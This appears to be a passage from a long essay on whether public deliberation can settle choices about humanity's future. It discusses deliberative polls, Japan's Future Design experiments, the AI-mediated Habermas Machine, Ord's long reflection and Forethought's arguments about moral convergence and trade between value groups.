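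List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation has this effect, using 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. For each issue, they measured the largest share of people whose rankings fitted the same line. If people ranked four options at random, any given line would fit about a third of them.

On average, this share rose by 10 percentage points after deliberation. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received less public attention, such as how Texas should generate its electricity, and hardly changed on the three prominent ones, such as the future of the British monarchy. On the issues where the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among the half who knew most at the end and by 5 points among the rest. This suggests that people were not only copying the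 positions of politicians they liked.

Agreement about what to do did not generally increase. List and colleagues measured it, in effect, by the chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite option. That chance rose on only four of the 13 issues, and on average it fell by about 5 percentage points.

The public has given little thought to the size and length of humanity's future, so deliberation might produce a common line there too, but that line could leave out something important. Cal ranked settling last because he expected life on other planets to be miserable. If he moves it to second only because the group has started talking about how much humanity should change, the vote becomes easier because he has dropped his concern about suffering. The method works better for choices with a natural order, such as how much tax revenue neighbouring towns should share, than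 for choices that involve several separate values. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy also argue, partly from computer simulations, for qualifying the usual view that deliberation protects against circular majorities.

### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

The people who would live in these futures can't attend a deliberative poll. Future Design, a research programme associated with the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, asks some participants to speak for them.

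In an early laboratory experiment, 180 students at Kochi University of Technology formed groups of three, which made decisions one after another in chains of five. The first group could share either 3,600 or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum lowered both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, which then faced the same kind of choice. A chain would earn 9,000 yen in total if every group took the larger sum, and 13,500 if every group took the smaller one.

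Ordinary groups took the smaller sum 28 per cent of the time. In other chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups, though this person's pay still depended on what the present group took. These groups took the smaller sum 60 per cent of the time. By the end of the discussion, 54 per cent of the other two members favoured the smaller sum, compared with 28 per cent of people in ordinary groups.

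The evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests. The 60 groups formed 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so their choices may not have been independent. Students could also see later participants in the waiting room, which made "the future" much less remote than it usually is. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2017) reports a similar game in Bangladesh, where the role had no effect among urban people. Rural people chose the sustainable option much more often.

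The Japanese town of Yahaba has used the method for real decisions. *Significance of emerging practices adopting “Imaginary Future Generations” (Ministry of the Future)*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, describes a six-month exercise in 2015. Two groups of residents planned the town's future as themselves, and two planned it as people of the future. The groups then negotiated a joint plan, which kept more than half of the measures the "future" groups had proposed. To judge how much influence these groups had, we would also need to know how many of the other groups' measures survived. Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design* reports that the "future" participants told researchers six months later that they had been able to reconcile the interests of both generations.

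In 2017, another 26 residents of Yahaba discussed public housing and facilities first as themselves and then, wearing festival coats as a reminder, as citizens of 2050. In a third session, they could choose either viewpoint or combine them. Agreement that people today were responsible for the problems under discussion averaged 3.25 out of 5 after the second session and 4.00 after the third. But only 20 people completed the last questionnaire, and no comparison group met three times without switching viewpoints. The organisers invited 1,000 residents and took the first 26 who accepted, so the participants may already have cared more than most about the town's future.

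### Whether the role uncovers a concern or creates one

People who speak for future generations may come to care about them by arguing their case, so their concern afterwards doesn't show that they cared all along. A lawyer who spends a month defending a client may likewise come to believe in his innocence without having believed in it at the start.

Some evidence suggests that people already have at least part of the concern without playing a role. In two experiments with more than 2,200 participants in total, *When money is not enough* (2026) found that people managed a shared resource more sustainably when they knew that their choices would affect a later generation. Moderate payments alone did not have this effect, though payments and awareness together worked best. But knowledge cannot explain the whole effect of the role in Kochi, because the ordinary groups there also knew that later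 groups would bear the cost.

In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked some participants to imagine leading a committee for protecting future generations. This increased the moral concern they reported for future people. When participants had a limited amount of concern to distribute, they gave more of it to future generations and less to members of their own groups. The second finding is more informative, because people can report more concern for everyone without giving anything up. But in the first study, the comparison group read nothing, so some of the increase may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

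People can also feel more concern without acting on it. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report about climate change or an AI-written letter from the future. Some letters came from an unnamed future person and others from the parent's own future child. Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to an environmental charity.

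In *Can Individuals Caring Little about Future Generations Serve As Their Representatives?*, Nakagawa and Saijo (2020) propose that experiencing future generations' point of view motivates people to volunteer as their representatives. Their model fitted questionnaire answers from 187 participants in a deliberative experiment. But the answers would probably look similar if people who already wanted to help future generations had found it easier to imagine those generations' point of view.

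Researchers could test this more directly by asking some participants to speak for a group they have no reason to favour, such as the town's car owners. If they came to favour car owners as strongly as other participants favoured future people, then speaking for a group probably leads people to favour it, whichever group it is. If only speaking for future people had a lasting effect, and those participants gave their own reasons when they faced a new choice a month later, it would be more plausible that the role had uncovered a concern they already had.

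### A machine that drafts agreements

A weekend event can include only a few hundred people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI system to help groups agree more quickly. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains how it works:

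1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the group the winning drafts.
5. Members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

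The procedure takes about 15 minutes. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, but the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

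People may endorse a statement because it avoids the point on which they disagree. Ann, Ben and Cal could all approve of "humanity should take great care over its future and keep its options open", but a government could not use it to decide whether to settle another planet. The finding that groups became less divided is therefore more important than the popularity of the statements. But the groups may have become less divided partly because the statements were persuasively written. Researchers could check by showing some groups an equally polished statement that favoured one side. If those groups moved as far towards it, the machine's success would be little evidence of what their members had in common.

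The second model may also predict some people's rankings less accurately, for instance if they don't write in standard English. Their views would then count for less in the simulated election, even though the voting rule treats everyone equally. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues more generally that AI should support the human relationships in democratic deliberation. In this procedure, participants write to the machine and not to each other, so they may accept a common statement without having to answer someone who disagrees with them.

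Relatively few studies have examined how well AI tools for deliberation work, so much of the evidence still comes from the 2024 experiments. Those experiments dealt mainly with social and political questions that people could discuss in a few minutes. A question about whether humanity should last for 10,000 or 100,000 years would need more explanation, and the models might have to predict rankings that people had not yet formed.

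### How group discussion can mislead

Suppose seven people in a group of ten slightly favour a larger humanity. They may offer more arguments for it than the other three offer against it, simply because there are more of them, and the group may end up strongly in favour. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*. Groups can also become too uniform, or follow their most confident members.

*Deliberative Distortions?* argues that these effects depend on how organisers design the discussion. Random groups, active moderators and a briefing that gives both sides should reduce them. It also points out that outside influences partly shape people's opinions before a discussion, and that deliberation may undo this. A group has not necessarily been distorted when its members become more alike. If half of them arrived believing a false rumour, for example, their views may have converged because the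 discussion corrected it.

If participants in deliberative polls mainly conformed to one another, more of them should end up sharing a favourite option. List and colleagues found this on only four of their 13 issues. Conformity is a greater worry in Yahaba and with the Habermas Machine, because both procedures are meant to produce something all members of the group can accept.

Organisers have another kind of influence because they choose the briefing, the experts and the options. At America in One Room, an advisory committee whose members had different political outlooks checked the materials for balance. Such a committee would be harder to choose for a discussion of humanity's far future, where there are no established parties to represent. Even an accurate briefing could sway people, as the chart and the film swayed Nadia, so researchers could have independent teams write separate briefings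 and compare the results.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposed a much longer period of deliberation, which he called the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best, while avoiding irreversible steps. William MacAskill, another philosopher, has defended a similar idea. In the long reflection, people would do the thinking themselves rather than have an AI work out what they would conclude, as in coherent extrapolated volition.

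A reflection lasting centuries would give people time to correct mistakes that a weekend of deliberation would miss. But somebody would have to stop impatient groups from making irreversible changes, such as filling distant planets with settlers. An authority strong enough to do this might also be strong enough to suppress conclusions it disliked. The people who finished the reflection would also be distant descendants of those who began it, so their conclusions might not be what anyone alive today would have preferred.

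The idea also leaves open whether this thinking would lead to *convergence*, meaning different people would arrive at the same preferences. If it didn't, humanity could spend centuries in discussion and still have to choose between the same options.

### Why present agreement might not last

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay MacAskill co-wrote, argues that most people probably would not come to agree. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and much of their disagreement about policy comes from disagreement about facts, but the essay gives several reasons not to expect this agreement to last.

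Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people can want them for different reasons. Suppose one person values only pleasure and another values only getting what one wants. Both would support a new hospital. But if technology let them redesign their lives completely, the first might choose permanent bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might find nearly worthless.

People also adjust their moral views under pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to abandon polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If everyone had enough power to ignore such pressure, people might disagree more than they do now.

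Finally, people have done little moral reflection so far, so their agreement now is poor evidence that they would agree after much more of it. Two walkers who leave the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles. The comparison doesn't show that people would diverge, since two walkers in a valley may both end up at the river. The two sides disagree about whether anything would similarly bring people's views together as they reflect.

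Forethought is also cautious about treating moral progress as evidence of convergence. Many countries have moved towards democracy and equal rights, but they might have developed differently if another power had industrialised first or won the Second World War. We also judge the change by modern values, so we would expect it to look like progress. Some past improvements happened because victims of injustice could protest, which chickens and future people cannot do.

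The essay's main argument can be put as follows:

1. Only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible.
2. So people would have to agree very precisely about what is valuable, and be willing to act on it, to reach such a future by common agreement.
3. If there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, they may seem so strange that people would not want to act on them.
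4. If there are no such facts, nothing would lead people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting to exactly the same view.
5. So most people probably would not converge on the right view and act on it.

The fourth step is a strong claim if it requires exact agreement. Two people could both become utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible and still disagree about which experiences are happiest, or whether a computer could have them. They might also make different choices about how far to trust their first intuitions and when to stop reflecting.

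The third step is less certain. Someone who learned a surprising moral truth might come to care about it, just as people have come to care about the suffering of strangers. Forethought replies that people might avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices, much as some avoid being lectured about giving to charity. Even very intelligent AI advisers might not help, because people could choose advisers who already shared their outlook.

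The argument depends heavily on its first step, which the essay takes from an earlier essay in the same series. Someone who thinks that any long future with free and healthy people would be nearly as good as possible can reject that step. On their view, a good future would require only rough agreement, and the public may be much closer to that. The argument also does little to undermine agreement that extinction would be bad, since people can want to prevent it without agreeing on what should happen afterwards.

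Even if people would come to agree under good conditions, they may never get the chance. They could die out, or a small group could make permanent decisions too early. Competition could lead to a future that no one chose, and false ideas could spread because they are catchy. These possibilities give people reason to protect their ability to reflect, whether or not they expect to agree.

### Trading instead of agreeing

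People who never come to agree might still be able to give each other most of what they want. Forethought considers this more promising than universal agreement. In its example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both then think the world is better, though neither has persuaded the other.

The same could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose humanity can reach 100 galaxies. One group, the Settled, mostly wants a good human civilisation in the Milky Way. The other, the Expanders, wants as many happy lives as possible and does not care where they are. If each group scores a future from 0 to 100, the results might look like this:

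| Arrangement | Value to the Settled | Value to the Expanders |
|---|---|---|
| The Settled control everything | 100 | 0 |
| The groups divide every galaxy equally | 50 | 50 |
| The Settled take the Milky Way and the Expanders take the rest | 95 | 99 |

The last arrangement works because the groups want different things. If both wanted as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, every galaxy one group gained would be a loss to the other, unless they found a use that both valued. Forethought gives the example of a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, which might satisfy people who care mainly about happiness as well as people who care mainly about wisdom. But Forethought expects trade to achieve much less when each group has an exact idea of the best use of every resource.

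Trade also allows threats. Someone who is indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless people who care about animals pay him. If they pay, they lose resources they could have used for good, and if he carries out the threat, the result could be terrible. Forethought thinks threats could make some futures worse than extinction. Concentrated power is another danger, because a group with no resources has nothing to offer in trade, and a majority might ban something a minority values greatly.

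MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After considering these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures are personal judgments that depend on the essay's demanding idea of a good future. But the increase shows that he regards compromise as a real reason for hope, even though he doesn't expect general agreement.

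Trade could help with some conflicts between present and future people. A group that cares mainly about the living might accept strict limits on dangerous research in return for more spending on medicine. But the risk of extinction is much harder to divide than galaxies. If one group launches a superintelligence that kills everyone, those who wanted to wait die too. If the launch is delayed for 20 years, a woman of 80 may lose her only chance of a much longer life, and the others may have nothing to give her that would make up for it.
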